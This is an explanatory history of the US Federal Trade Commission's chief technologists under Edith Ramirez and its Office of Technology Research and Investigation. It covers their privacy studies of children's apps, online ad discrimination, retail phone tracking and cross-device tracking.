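# Edith Ramirez and technical expertise at the US Federal Trade Commission: the chief technologists and OTech

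## Why did the FTC need technologists, and what did Ramirez start with?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. Edith Ramirez, who chaired it from March 2013 to early 2017, appointed three chief technologists, Latanya Sweeney, Ashkan Soltani and Lorrie Cranor, to advise an agency of lawyers and economists. In 2015 the FTC turned a small unit that worked on smartphones and apps into the broader Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTech). The chief technologist post and the original unit both dated from the chairmanship of Ramirez's predecessor, Jon Leibowitz. She started with one professor on leave in the post and a unit of six people, only one of whom was a technologist.

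### What the FTC has to prove

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners head it, no more than three from one party, and the President picks the chair. Staff in three bureaus do most of the investigating and negotiate settlements. The Bureau of Consumer Protection handles consumer cases, including those about privacy. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University computer scientist, was chief technologist when Ramirez took over. In *Life Amidst the Lawyers* (2013), the slides of a talk about his year at the FTC, he called it the closest thing the US has to a general privacy regulator. But the agency writes few rules (children's online privacy is an exception), so it mostly acts after the fact and against one company at a time. Its usual legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices.

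Deception is generally easier to prove than unfairness. A company is being deceptive if its privacy policy promises not to sell personal information and it then does, or if it promises to keep data secure but ignores standard industry practice. Bellovin gave both examples in his first post on the agency's blog, which Gianchandani (2012) quoted in *One-on-One With New FTC Chief Technologist Steven Bellovin*.

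The FTC can bring an unfairness case without a broken promise, but it has to show more. David Vladeck, who directed the Bureau under Leibowitz, explained to the news organisation ProPublica why Google's Street View project would have made a hard unfairness case. He said the agency needs actual or incipient harm to consumers, and that consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The statute adds that benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the harm. Bellovin also found the agency preoccupied with harm, and gave "What is the harm from this privacy breach?" as an example of an important question there.

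In most privacy cases, the FTC cannot fine a company for a first offence, even if it wins. Instead, it obtains a consent order, a settlement that governs the company's later conduct, and can seek a fine if the company breaks it. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating an earlier settlement over its Buzz social network, as Talking Points Memo reported in *FTC's New Chief Technologist*. When Ramirez became chair, the agency's authority over data security was in dispute. The FTC had sued the hotel company Wyndham, alleging that poor security let hackers in three times in under two years, and Wyndham argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. A federal appeals court sided with the FTC in August 2015.

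All of these cases depend on what a product does. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, a 2023 post announcing the FTC's new Office of Technology, describes how staff investigated this in the 1930s, when radio carried many false advertisements. They requested copies of the advertisements along with samples and formulas of the product, then consulted scientists at other federal agencies. An app is harder to examine this way, because checking the claims on its web page means examining the traffic between a phone and companies the phone's owner may never have heard of.

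The 2023 post argued that the FTC could no longer rely on hiring an outside expert for each case, because too many cases now need one. The post was also a recruitment notice, so it was likely to favor hiring staff, but there is a simpler reason to agree with it, which is that somebody has to notice the broken promise before there is a case to hire an expert for.

### A promise that only network traffic can check

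In the summer of 2012, FTC staff tested a children's app whose privacy disclosure said "We do not share or sell this information to third parties", with an exception for government agencies. A parent or a lawyer could read that, use the app and see nothing to contradict it.

The FTC's *Mobile Apps for Kids* (2012) describes how staff tested apps. They installed each app on a test phone, connected the phone to its own wireless access point, and routed its traffic through a desktop computer that recorded everything sent and received. They already knew the phone's number, its location and its device ID, a string of letters and numbers that uniquely identifies a phone. After using the app, they searched the recording for those values to see where each had gone. In this case, all three had gone to multiple advertising networks.

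The recording shows what data left the phone and who received it, but some legal questions remain open. "This information" in the disclosure referred to the user's email address and "personal information", and a defence lawyer might argue that a device ID is neither. The phone number would be harder to explain away. FTC staff called the disclosure troubling but did not name the app or determine whether it had broken the law.

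The FTC did bring a similar case, against the maker of a popular flashlight app. Jessica Rich, whom Ramirez made director of the Bureau, described it in a speech, *FTC 2016* (2015). The company had told users that it would collect data only for certain internal housekeeping purposes, but the FTC alleged that the app sent each phone's location and device ID to advertising networks.

Investigators also need to preserve copies of websites and apps, because companies under investigation frequently change them and staff must be able to prove that a misleading statement appeared on a particular day. The FTC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2014) for its Mobile/Internet Lab gives this as a reason for the lab's work. The lab's phones and computers used connections separate from the agency's network, so staff could visit sites that the office filters blocked and handle malicious software safely.

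### One adviser in the chair's office

In November 2010, Leibowitz named the first chief technologist, Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was already a part-time consultant to the agency. In the FTC announcement, Leibowitz said that Felten would bring expertise on "high-technology markets and computer security" and would contribute to the agency's coming privacy recommendations and enforcement actions. The appointment was for one year, on leave from the university, according to Princeton University's *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist* (2010). But Felten served from January 2011 to August 2012, and Bellovin took over that September.

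Bellovin, whose slides give the best account of the job, belonged to the chair's office and advised on any case that involved technology, whether a merger, a scam or a security breach. Other commissioners could also ask for his help. He spent much of his time with the Bureau's privacy lawyers, teaching them about cryptography, security practice and how companies typically develop software. He told Talking Points Memo that his role was to "understand the underlying technology and translate it".

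Bellovin's one concrete example is the revision of the children's privacy rules. He recalled that the chairman favoured an approach that was inconsistent with how the web works. Bellovin wrote a memo explaining the problem and proposing an alternative, and in his view the final rule "got it right". He gave no details, and this is his own account of his success. Still, a memo from inside the agency, at the drafting stage, could plausibly change a rule when a computer scientist's public comment could not.

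He said he "rarely worked on specific cases in any depth", because that was not his role. If he wanted something done, he had to persuade someone else to do it.

### Six people in the Bureau

The Mobile Technology Unit, set up in 2012, helped Bureau staff with law enforcement investigations and ran surveys of apps, according to Rich, who said that she created it. Its six members in mid-2012 were a paralegal, a program specialist, two attorneys, a technologist and the director, Patricia Poss, who was also a lawyer. Those details come from a ProPublica investigation by Peter Maass, which eCampus News republished as *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012). Maass counted one privacy technologist in the Bureau's privacy division and one more in its financial practices division.

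The FTC was also short of equipment. It had issued Poss a BlackBerry that could not run most of the apps consumers used, and the agency's security filters blocked Apple's app store on her office computer. To look at the market she was supposed to watch, she had to visit a lab or use her own phones, and she chose the phones. Felten told Maass, "We could for sure do more if we had more people".

The FTC objected strongly to the article, chiefly to its headline. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, had revealed that Google was bypassing iPhone privacy settings to place tracking cookies, and Maass wrote that Mayer had found this before the FTC did. Cecelia Prewett (2012), the agency's public affairs director, replied that no outsider could know when the FTC had learned of the tracking, since its investigations are secret. She also pointed to 40 data security cases and 16 children's privacy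 cases. It is still unclear who found the cookies first, but that matters less for judging what Ramirez inherited than the staffing figures and Poss's account of her phones, which Prewett did not dispute in her letter.

The unit's first report on children's apps, in February 2012, had covered only what 400 apps disclosed to parents before download. For the second, published that December, staff also tested the apps. They searched Apple's and Google's stores for the word "kids" and randomly picked 200 of the first 480 results from each. Four of the Android apps disappeared before testing, which left 396. Staff used each one once, with the recording set-up described above.

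They found that 235 apps, or 59%, transmitted a device ID. Of these, 223 sent it to advertising networks, analytics companies or other third parties, and only 44 of those 223 had any privacy disclosure. Twelve apps transmitted the phone's location and three transmitted its number. Of 24 apps whose developers said they contained no advertising, ten contained it.

The device ID makes the small figures for location more important than they seem. One advertising network received data from 31 of the apps. Two sent it the phone's location, and the other 29 sent information such as the app's name and how long the child had used it. All of them included the same device ID, so the network could match the location to everything else it held on that phone. Staff could not tell whether any network did this because they had not asked the companies how they used the data.

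The numbers are probably too low. Staff tested each app in one place and only over Wi-Fi, so they would have missed anything triggered by a change of location or a mobile network connection. They could also read only unencrypted traffic. The sample came from two stores' results for one search word, which are not quite the same as the apps that children use. Neither weakness much affects the main finding that many apps shared data without telling parents. That finding led staff to open several non-public investigations, three months before Ramirez became chair. The unit later surveyed health apps and, in a study published in August 2014, mobile shopping apps.

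One adviser could not have done this work. Testing 400 apps takes phones, a lab and people with weeks to spend on it. Helping investigators takes someone who is there when they decide what to ask a company for, and still there the following year, when a professor serving as adviser has gone back to teaching. The unit had one technologist, sat in one bureau and was responsible for mobile technology, while Bellovin advised the chair on subjects from cryptography to antitrust.

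### Why Ramirez and Rich wanted more

Ramirez's statements about her appointees were brief. In the FTC's November 2013 announcement of Sweeney's appointment, she said that "technology issues are increasingly central to the FTC's work" and praised Sweeney's research on anonymising consumer data. She appointed Andrea Matwyshyn, a scholar of privacy and data security law, as a policy adviser at the same time, and said Matwyshyn's insights would help the agency "protect consumer privacy while promoting innovation". *Tech at FTC* (Soltani, 2014) describes Ramirez's goal in nearly the same terms. The goal is reasonable, but it does not explain why lawyers could not pursue it alone.

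Rich, who had been at the FTC for most of her career when Ramirez made her Bureau director in June 2013, came closer to an explanation in her 2015 speech. She argued that consumer protection had long relied on disclosures, privacy policies, and the idea that people can choose whom they do business with. Many new devices had small screens or none, which left little room for a disclosure. And many of the companies that received people's data were "behind the scenes, unknown to us", so people could not read their privacy policies or decide to avoid them.

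The 2012 survey supports the part about unseen companies. The 223 apps sent data to just 30 third parties, which the disclosures generally failed to identify. The survey gives less support to the part about screens. Staff read the app store pages on a desktop computer, which had plenty of room for a privacy disclosure, but four in five apps had none because developers had mostly not tried to provide one.

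Rich wanted the Bureau to have the people and resources to find out where consumers' data goes when consumers cannot see this for themselves. In June 2016, in *FTC Year in Review*, she spoke of "bulking up our technological know-how". She did not think the law needed replacing, since Congress had designed the FTC Act to be flexible. But the law professor Frank Pasquale, who had urged the agency to admit where its technical capacity was lacking, argued in *FTC Agonistes* (2012) that it was also short of money and lacked the power to impose fines large enough to deter anyone. Hiring technologists would help the FTC catch more companies, but it would not increase the fines the agency could impose.

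Even hiring was slow in Ramirez's first year. Bellovin had replaced Felten as chief technologist within days of Felten's departure in August 2012. When Bellovin left in August 2013, the post stayed empty until Sweeney arrived in January 2014, according to the dates on the FTC's *Lorrie Faith Cranor* biography page.

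## What did Sweeney, Soltani and Cranor do as chief technologists?

Latanya Sweeney came from Harvard, where she was a professor of government and technology and ran the Data Privacy Lab she had founded. She had spent much of her career showing that data without names can still identify people, and Ramirez singled out this work when she announced the appointment.

Her best-known demonstration dates from 1997, when William Weld was governor of Massachusetts. She found Weld's health information in medical data that seemed anonymous, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Latanya Sweeney and Andrea Matwyshyn to Join FTC*. A state agency had released records of public employees' hospital visits without names, but with each patient's birth date, sex and postal code. The voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, gave the same three details along with each voter's name. Weld was the only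 voter on the list with his combination of the three, so the hospital record with those values was almost certainly his.

Companies often promise to share data only in anonymous form. Whether they keep that promise depends on what other information the recipient can match with the data.

### An ad that asked about arrests

Sweeney's other well-known study began when a Google search for her own name produced an ad suggesting that she might have an arrest record. The ad was from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and the company's database held no arrest under her name. Searches for names such as Jill Foley brought up neutral ads from the same company, although it did have an arrest record under the name Jill Foley.

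To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, started with 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies of names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She looked for real people with those names, for instance by searching for "Ebony PhD", and collected 2,184 full names. She then searched for those full names on two websites that showed Google's ads.

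Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine drew ads suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86% of searches on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. For Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29% of searches on the first site and 0 to 60% on the second. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which drew arrest ads in 81% of searches on the first site and 100% on the second. On the site with more ads, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely overall to get an arrest ad. That gap is much smaller than the one between DeShawn and Jill, so those names must lie towards the ends of the range.

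The cause is harder to establish. An advertiser gives Google the search terms, several versions of the ad and a bid, and Google's system selects what to show. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose in Google's system, perhaps because people clicked more often on the arrest version beside some names and the system learned to show it there. Sweeney could not see inside the system to check. Later work makes this explanation more plausible. Upturn's *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare* describes research in which Facebook skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by race and gender even when advertisers had chosen a broad audience.

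Sweeney thought that employment discrimination law would seldom help the people named in these ads. She also asked whether an ad that hints at an arrest is misleading when nobody of that name has a record, which is close to the question the FTC asks in a deception case. By early 2014 Sweeney was chief technologist, but the FTC had still not brought a case based on her finding. It did act against Instant Checkmate then, for advertising itself to employers and landlords while denying that it was a consumer reporting agency. The settlement did not address the company's ad targeting, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Big Data Workshop*.

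### The blog and the first fellows

Much of Sweeney's work in office is on Tech@FTC, the chief technologist's blog, where she wrote under her own name with a disclaimer that the views were not the agency's. In February 2014 she wrote about shops that track customers' phones, and in March about Apple billing parents for their children's in-app purchases.

In her most ambitious post, *Technology Science*, published in May, Sweeney (2014) argued that many conflicts between technology and society come from design choices that would have been cheap to change at the start. Sony's 1983 camcorder, for example, had no mute button, so people who filmed in public also recorded conversations, which broke wiretapping laws in some states. A button would have cost a fraction of a penny. She contrasted this with SSL, the encryption that Netscape built into web browsers in the 1990s, which made it safe to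 send a credit card number without a change in the law. She proposed a new discipline, "technology science", to find such solutions early.

Sweeney conceded that an enforcement agency could not have ordered Sony to add the button. It could have advised the company and warned consumers, but only if someone at the agency had foreseen the problem. The post works better as an argument for research inside the FTC than as a plan for enforcement, and she ended it by announcing some research. The FTC's *Blog Posts Tagged with Fellowships* explains that the Summer Research Fellowships in Technology and Data Governance brought in students to work with the chief technologist for ten weeks. The first four fellows were two undergraduates, a doctoral student and a young consultant.

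### Which ads reached which readers

Sweeney and one of the fellows, Jinyan Zang, presented their study on 15 September 2014 at the workshop that led to the FTC's big data report (2016). Sweeney began with the Pittsburgh Courier, once the most widely circulated Black newspaper in the country (workshop transcript, FTC, *Big Data*, 2014). A century earlier, its staff reviewed every ad for fear of insulting readers. Now an ad network fills the space on the paper's website, and no one on the staff checks the ads first.

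To see the results of such a system, the two used MixRank, a service that records which ads appear on which websites and leaves out ads based on a person's browsing history. Their main example was a site for the centenary of Omega Psi Phi, a historically Black fraternity. It carried ads for graduate degrees and luxury holidays, but also for a criminal lawyer and, in flashing colours, arrest records.

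The fraternity's site also carried credit card ads. Sweeney and Zang listed 25 harshly criticised cards and 25 highly praised ones, and found that the site had shown ads for two of the criticised cards and none of the praised ones. Ads for one praised card, American Express Blue, appeared on the sites of Harvard's and Yale's alumni magazines. Ads for First Premier, a much criticised card, appeared on sites about James Taylor, GI Joe and blowguns, among which the researchers saw no theme.

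The lists were a rough measure of cards' reputations among people who write about credit cards. According to Sweeney and Zang's slides, a card qualified if at least one top Google result for the "best" or "worst" credit cards mentioned it. The criticised list included Visa Black, a card for affluent customers.

Sweeney concluded cautiously that too many of one ad, or too few of another, "could lead to a disparate impact". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to this sort of claim. "It's not enough to say there might be a problem," he told the workshop, according to Nextgov's *FTC Investigates 'Discrimination by Algorithm'* (2014). The objection is fair for this study, since nobody measured whether anyone had ended up with a worse card. But Julie Brill, one of the commissioners, gave an example that day of why a possible problem can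 be worth studying before there is proof. In 2003 Congress had told the FTC and the Federal Reserve to study whether credit scores were acting as proxies for race. After long studies, both found that the scores they examined largely were not, and the finding was useful to lenders as well as borrowers.

The second presentation, on 29 October, was about fraud. Ramirez opened that workshop by citing an FTC survey in which 17.3% of African Americans and 13.4% of Latinos reported experiencing fraud in 2011, compared with 9% of non-Hispanic whites. Sweeney and Zang wanted to know whether ads in the areas where fraud is common reach some groups more than others. They first worked out which groups visit which websites, using browsing records for 46,000 American households from the measurement company comScore.

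Their slides, which the FTC (2014) published, define an "exclusivity index". It is the percentage of a group that visits a site, divided by the sum of those percentages for all comparable groups. If 10% of Black households visit a site and 2% of white, Asian and Hispanic households each do, the site's index for Black households is 10/16, or about 0.63. The researchers dropped sites that few people in any group visited. Of the rest, they kept sites with an index more than two standard deviations above the group's average. This cut over four million sites to 5,756. A site can pass this test and still have many visitors from other groups, as Zang pointed out about footlocker.com. The slides leave open whether fraud-related ads appeared more often on these sites.

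### A sample of 111 ads

The same slides include a smaller comparison between the websites of the Miami Herald and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald, which had the same owner and ad network. The fellows sampled 60 ads from the Miami Herald and 51 from El Nuevo Herald. On the Miami Herald site 97% of the ads were in English, while on El Nuevo Herald 63% were in Spanish. The Miami Herald had more general shopping ads, and El Nuevo Herald had more for phone service and fast food. One slide, titled "Anecdotal exploration raises a question", compared one ad out of 61 on the Miami Herald site with two out of 52 on El Nuevo Herald.

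The difference in language is far too big to be chance, but the sample is much weaker evidence about the types of ad. If a category makes up 25% of 60 ads, its true share on the site could easily be anywhere from 14% to 36%. For rare ads the sample is nearly useless. If three ads of some kind fell at random among the 113, two or more of them would land on El Nuevo Herald 44% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 ads from each site to have a four in five chance of detecting a real doubling from 2% to 4%. Even these calculations overstate the sample's precision, because they treat every ad as a separate draw, when one campaign can account for many of a site's ads for weeks. The slides mark some of the ads as World Cup ads.

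The other problem is that advertisers have an ordinary reason to put Spanish ads on a Spanish site, and collecting more ads would not solve it. To show unequal treatment, a researcher has to change the group and keep everything else the same. Sweeney came closer to this in 2013, when she searched for different names on the same website and looked for the same company's ads. To show harm, a researcher would also have to find out who accepted the offers and on what terms.

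FTC staff later reused the Miami counts in a slide presentation, *Protecting Consumers in a World of Big Data*. They kept the word "anecdotal", but an earlier slide has the caption "Who you are affects what you see". The counts show only that the newspaper a person reads affects the ads they see.

### Soltani and the shoppers' phones

Sweeney had already left by the October workshop, though sources differ on the date. The FTC's list of past chief technologists gives September 2014 as both the end of her term and the start of Ashkan Soltani's. But the agency announced Soltani's appointment on 21 October, the date of Engadget's *FTC appoints privacy consultant as its new Chief Technologist* (2014), and said in its press release that he would join in November, according to the Benton Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*. Sweeney said on 29 October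 that her tenure "has just ended", in the transcript of the FTC's *Fraud Affects Every Community Workshop* (2014), which fits the press release better than the list. On either account, she served less than ten months.

In her May post, Sweeney had pointed out that every chief technologist so far had a doctorate in computer science, and suggested that such training affects how deeply someone can engage with technology. Soltani instead had a master's degree in information management and had made his name investigating companies and governments. He had worked at the FTC in 2010 and 2011 as one of its first staff technologists. As a journalist, he co-wrote Washington Post stories based on documents about government surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked, and he shared in the paper's 2014 Pulitzer Prize. His clients in 2013 included the Post, The Wall Street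 Journal, several state attorneys general and the FTC, according to The Hill's *New FTC chief technologist worked on Snowden docs*.

Ramirez said only that online and mobile platforms were evolving quickly and would "remain a key focus for the FTC". In the Associated Press' *FTC names privacy expert as chief technologist* (2014), Jeff Chester, who ran a privacy watchdog group, took Soltani's appointment as a sign of closer scrutiny of data collection and said, "He understands how the industry operates."

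Soltani (2015) explained how shops can track customers through their phones in a post titled *Privacy trade-offs in retail tracking*. It appeared in April 2015, a week after the FTC announced its settlement with Nomi Technologies, a company that tracked shoppers. A phone looking for Wi-Fi regularly broadcasts its MAC address, a hardware number that normally stays the same for the life of the phone. Sensors in a shop pick up this address, so the shop can tell how often a phone comes back and where it goes.

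Nomi stored a hash of each phone's address instead of the address itself. A hash is a string of characters that a formula produces from the address. Soltani explained in the post, on the FTC's website, why this protects people less than it seems to. The same address always gives the same hash, so the hash still labels the phone. The address is also easy to recover, because anyone can hash the possible addresses in advance and look for a match, and free tables for this already existed. Soltani suggested adding a value that changes with the time or the shop before hashing. A phone would then get a new label in each shop or, for example, each week, and the company could not link the phone's visits over long periods. The shop would lose some information about returning customers, which is the trade-off in the post's title.

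He was also sceptical about opting out. People had to find their phone's MAC address and type it into a website, and doing the same for a fitness tracker is difficult. The sensors would still collect the signal, because companies applied the opt-out only after collecting it.

None of this was new to specialists. Sweeney had covered the same practice a year earlier, but she had mostly suggested alternatives, such as apps that would reward shoppers for agreeing to be tracked. Soltani's post explains the system in terms a lawyer could use to judge a company's claims. Terrell McSweeny, a commissioner, described Nomi's methods to an audience in August 2015 and added, "This is where Ashkan helps me understand what is going on," according to Dark Reading's *FTC to Black Hat Attendees*.

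Soltani and McSweeny spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and then at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows it. At DEF CON, in *How to Hack Government*, McSweeny and Soltani (2015) promised to explain how researchers' skills could inform FTC investigations. Soltani told the Black Hat audience that if they don't take part in policy debates, "other people will". He also said that telling powerful attorneys they are wrong "can be fun sometimes".

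The FTC had a practical reason to reach out to hackers, whose work brings some cases to the agency's attention, McSweeny said in an interview for the National Consumers League's *Thought Leaders series*. This outreach began before Soltani arrived, with the FTC's first DEF CON contest, on catching illegal robocallers, in August 2014. But hackers already knew him, and when he left, Ramirez credited him with attracting "new tech talent to the agency". He also helped to create OTech.

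### Cranor and the people who read disclosures

Ramirez announced Lorrie Cranor's appointment in December 2015, and Cranor started in January 2016, on leave from Carnegie Mellon University. Her laboratory there studies usable privacy and security, meaning whether ordinary people can understand and operate the protections they have. In the FTC's announcement, Ramirez pointed to fitness trackers and other connected devices and said that Cranor would help guide the agency's work on new technologies. MediaPost's *FTC hires online privacy guru Lorrie Cranor* cited her 2012 criticism that the ad industry treated its own privacy standards as "entirely optional" and that no regulator had stepped in.

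Cranor's main duty was to advise Ramirez and the other commissioners. Most such advice is private, but her posts on the FTC's blog show some of the subjects. In 2016 she wrote about how the advertising network InMobi allegedly tracked people's location without permission, and about the risk that police data released to the public could identify victims of domestic violence and sexual assault. She also described how a thief had walked into a phone shop, claimed to be her and left with two new iPhones on her numbers. Such a theft can do more harm than adding charges to a bill, because whoever controls a phone number also receives the security codes that banks send to it. Cranor also served on the working group for a White House strategy on privacy research.

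The FTC workshop closest to Cranor's own field was held in September 2016 and covered how to test disclosures. Jessica Rich had complained the year before that consumer protection relied too much on disclosures. Cranor's approach was to test whether people notice and understand a disclosure before anyone relies on it, which a company can do with a small group of users. She reported on the workshop that November in a post, *Reflections on the FTC’s Disclosure Evaluation Workshop* (Cranor, 2016).

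Cranor also continued Soltani's outreach. eWeek reported that at DEF CON in 2016 she asked for research on whether people realise when they are talking to a bot. That autumn Tech@FTC, the blog she now ran, published a colleague's post about a new exemption from copyright law that let researchers acting in good faith look for security flaws in consumer devices.

In *Your research can help the FTC protect consumers*, published on 17 January, Cranor (2017) listed nine areas where the agency wanted help. They included how well disclosures work, how people value privacy, and new advertising practices. She also asked about new ways to pay and lend, and about fraud aimed at older people or minorities, according to Nextgov's *FTC’s Plea To Academia* (2017). For its own research, OTech wanted tools that could automatically detect fraud, tracking, insecure devices and "discrimination in algorithms".

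### About a year each

The short terms had advantages. A Harvard or Carnegie Mellon professor is more likely to accept a year in Washington than a career there, and can speak bluntly because the next job does not depend on the agency. Soltani's reputation meant that people at Black Hat listened to him when they might not have listened to an FTC lawyer. The academic ties could also outlast the appointment, as when Sweeney returned after her term to present the fellows' work.

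Frequent turnover among chief technologists was a drawback because FTC cases can take years. The FTC's complaint against Nomi concerned data from January to September 2013, and the agency announced the settlement in April 2015. In between, Bellovin left, the post stood empty, Sweeney served and left, and Soltani arrived. Soltani happened to know the subject because he had spoken at the FTC's seminar on phone tracking while Sweeney was in office.

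The chief technologists' short terms hurt their research more than their advice. Two of the requests on Cranor's list, about fraud in particular communities and discrimination by algorithms, were questions that Sweeney and her fellows had raised in 2014. Sweeney left within weeks of presenting the first results, and more than two years later the FTC was asking outside researchers to take up the questions. A longer term might not have settled them, since they needed far more data than four people could gather in a summer.

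## What was OTech, and what did its studies find?

Jessica Rich announced OTech on the FTC's blog on 23 March 2015. It stayed in her Bureau of Consumer Protection, and Kristin Cohen, who had been running the Mobile Technology Unit, became its head. The range of subjects changed most. According to the FTC's press release, OTech would work on privacy and data security, new ways to pay, big data, algorithmic transparency and the Internet of Things (cars, home appliances and other everyday objects with an internet connection). Algorithmic transparency means making it possible to see how automated systems reach decisions about people.

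OTech's staff grew much less than its mandate. Soltani said in Nextgov's *FTC Launches Investigative Arm to Tackle Internet of Things, Big Data* that about 15 lawyers and technologists would move over from the old unit, and the FTC planned to hire two more people and a handful of interns. The old unit had six members in 2012, so most of its growth came before it became OTech. Soltani thought the same people could investigate refrigerators as well as phones because "the actual investigative technique is often the same".

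One new post was for a research coordinator, who would run OTech's projects and help turn the findings into policy. *FTC Expands Its Technology Investigations Office to Protect Consumers* (Weiss, 2015) also describes a two-year fellowship for recent graduates, who would advise the FTC's attorneys and design research. The fellowship would last longer than any chief technologist had served.

By November 2015, OTech had a policy director, Justin Brookman. He came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and had earlier headed the New York attorney general's internet bureau, according to the FTC's *Speaker Bios* for a workshop that month. Joe Calandrino, a computer scientist, joined as research director in 2016. By January 2016, Cohen was no longer in charge, and Dan Salsburg, a lawyer who had supervised the Bureau's spam and internet fraud cases, was acting chief. Salsburg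 had the same title in April 2018, when the FTC updated its *Office of Technology Research and Investigation* page.

In September 2015 OTech repeated the 2012 survey of children's apps. Staff took the first 200 results from each of the two app stores and excluded 36 unsuitable apps, according to the FTC's *Appendix 1* (2015). Of the remaining 364, more than 45% linked to a privacy policy on their store page, up from 20% in 2012, the FTC reported. The method had barely changed, so the improvement is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because the FTC had published the first surveys and had also revised its children's privacy rules in between.

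### How a company can link two devices

OTech's most detailed study from Ramirez's time is about cross-device tracking, the linking of a person's activity on several devices into one profile. *Cross-Device Tracking* (Brookman, Rouge and colleagues, 2017) explains the two main methods. In probabilistic matching, a company infers from circumstantial evidence that two devices have the same user. In deterministic matching, it relies on something the user typed, such as an email address.

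The paper's example of probabilistic matching involves a phone and two computers. Devices on the same home or office network usually share an IP address, the number that websites see when a device connects. The phone shares an address with one computer on weekdays and with the other on nights and weekends. An advertising company that receives traffic from all three devices can infer, without knowing the person's name, that one person probably carries the phone between a work computer and a home computer.

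Strangers in a coffee shop also share an IP address, so companies look for more evidence, such as similar browsing. If two devices both visit a fan site for the New Orleans Pelicans, a certain technology blog and a site about Capitol Hill, they probably have the same user, because few people read all three. Brookman and colleagues cite accuracy estimates for probabilistic matching as high as 97.3%.

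The simplest deterministic method is to watch for logins. Logging in to a social network on a phone and a laptop links both devices to the same account. The network can also record visits to the many other websites that carry its buttons or ads, even if the person doesn't click on anything.

A tracking company that has no users of its own can get the same result from other companies' logins. Suppose a person uses one email address to log in to a news site on a laptop and a shopping site on a phone. Each site sends the tracking company a hash of the address. Soltani had explained when he wrote about shops that the same address always gives the same hash. The company can therefore match the two hashes and link the devices without receiving the address.

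### An invented person visits 100 websites

OTech wanted to know how much of this it could observe from the user's side. Staff chose the 20 most popular websites in each of five categories: games, sports, news, shopping and reference. They set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) with the same IP address so that they would look like two computers in one home. They used OpenWPM, a free tool from Princeton University, to browse the sites and record the traffic.

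On the first machine, they invented a person and opened Google, Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft accounts in that person's name. They then visited the 100 sites and created an account wherever they could, using the same Gmail address each time. On the second machine, they visited the sites again and logged in to those accounts. Finally, they visited all the sites once more on each machine without logging in, though many sites still remembered them. On every visit, they let the home page load and clicked one prominent link.

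Afterwards, the researchers searched the recordings for the invented person's email address and user name, both as typed and in common hashed or encoded forms. FTC staff had taken the same approach in 2012, when they searched apps' traffic for a phone's number and location. The researchers logged in to more sites than most people would, to give the sites every opportunity to share the information.

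In total, 861 third-party domains received traffic from both machines. These domains belonged to a smaller number of companies. Google alone runs several of them, and the 100 most common belonged to 64 companies. On an average run, 34 of the 100 sites connected to Tapad or Drawbridge, two firms that advertised themselves as specialists in cross-device tracking.

Sixteen sites sent the email address or user name, plain or hashed, to a total of 60 third-party domains. One of these sites sent hashes to 36 domains. Its privacy policy reserved the right to pass a hashed identifier to advertising partners.

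Staff also read the privacy policies. Only three of the 100 sites had policies that explicitly mentioned letting third parties track people across devices, and two of those shared an owner and a policy. Twelve policies referred to sharing hashed identifiers, which might have alerted a very careful reader, though it was unclear whether the purpose was to link devices. Two-thirds of the sites pointed to the advertising industry's opt-out programmes. But the Digital Advertising Alliance's opt-out covered only six of the ten most common third-party services, and the Network Advertising Initiative's covered five.

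### Why the traffic could not settle the question

Brookman and colleagues acknowledged that none of this proves that any company linked the two machines. Companies do the matching on their own servers, where users cannot see it. A company that gave both machines the same cookie value would have revealed that it had linked them. Staff found no such case, but a company can easily keep a separate cookie for each device and record the link elsewhere.

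The figure of 861 domains is therefore weak evidence of cross-device tracking. Any online advertiser collects an IP address and a cookie, so the number mostly shows how common third-party advertising is. The 16 sites are stronger evidence, because displaying an ad doesn't require an email address. But some of those sites may have been looking up customers' age or income with a data broker, or accidentally leaking user names in web addresses.

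Sixteen is also a minimum. Staff could recognise only common kinds of hash and could not see data that companies exchanged directly with each other. They tested browsers but not apps, where tracking may be easier because a phone has a permanent device ID. They also lost the data for two sites through a coding mistake.

The paper suggested that future research look for ads on one device that respond to browsing on another, which would have been a more direct test. Researchers would need a third device with no connection to the first two to rule out ads that everyone was seeing.

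The FTC published a staff report on cross-device tracking on 23 January 2017, in Ramirez's last weeks as chair. The FTC said in its announcement that the report drew on comments and discussions from a workshop held on 16 November 2015, and did not mention OTech's study. But Brookman had presented findings from the study at that workshop, according to AdExchanger's *Full Disclosure*.

Those findings were probably preliminary, because staff used a list of sites from mid-October and collected data for two months. The study therefore reached the staff report at least through the workshop, though it is unclear how much it influenced the text.

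In the report, FTC staff recommended that companies disclose cross-device tracking truthfully, offer choices about it, keep the data reasonably secure, and get express consent before tracking sensitive topics or precise location. The recommendation on disclosure fits OTech's finding about privacy policies. Staff also commended the two industry groups' efforts, according to *FTC Releases Cross-Device Tracking Report* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. That praise was generous, because OTech had found that many of the busiest third parties were not covered by the groups' opt-outs.

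### PrivacyCon

OTech could run only a few studies a year, so the FTC also invited outside researchers to present theirs. The first PrivacyCon, on 14 January 2016, had 19 presentations. Mondaq's *FTC’s PrivacyCon Highlights Consumer Privacy Perceptions and Targeting* put the audience at 400 in the room and 1,500 online. In her opening remarks, Ramirez said she hoped for a "two-way street", in which the agency would also tell researchers what work would help it most. Brookman, Salsburg and their colleague Aaron Alva joined the discussion panels.

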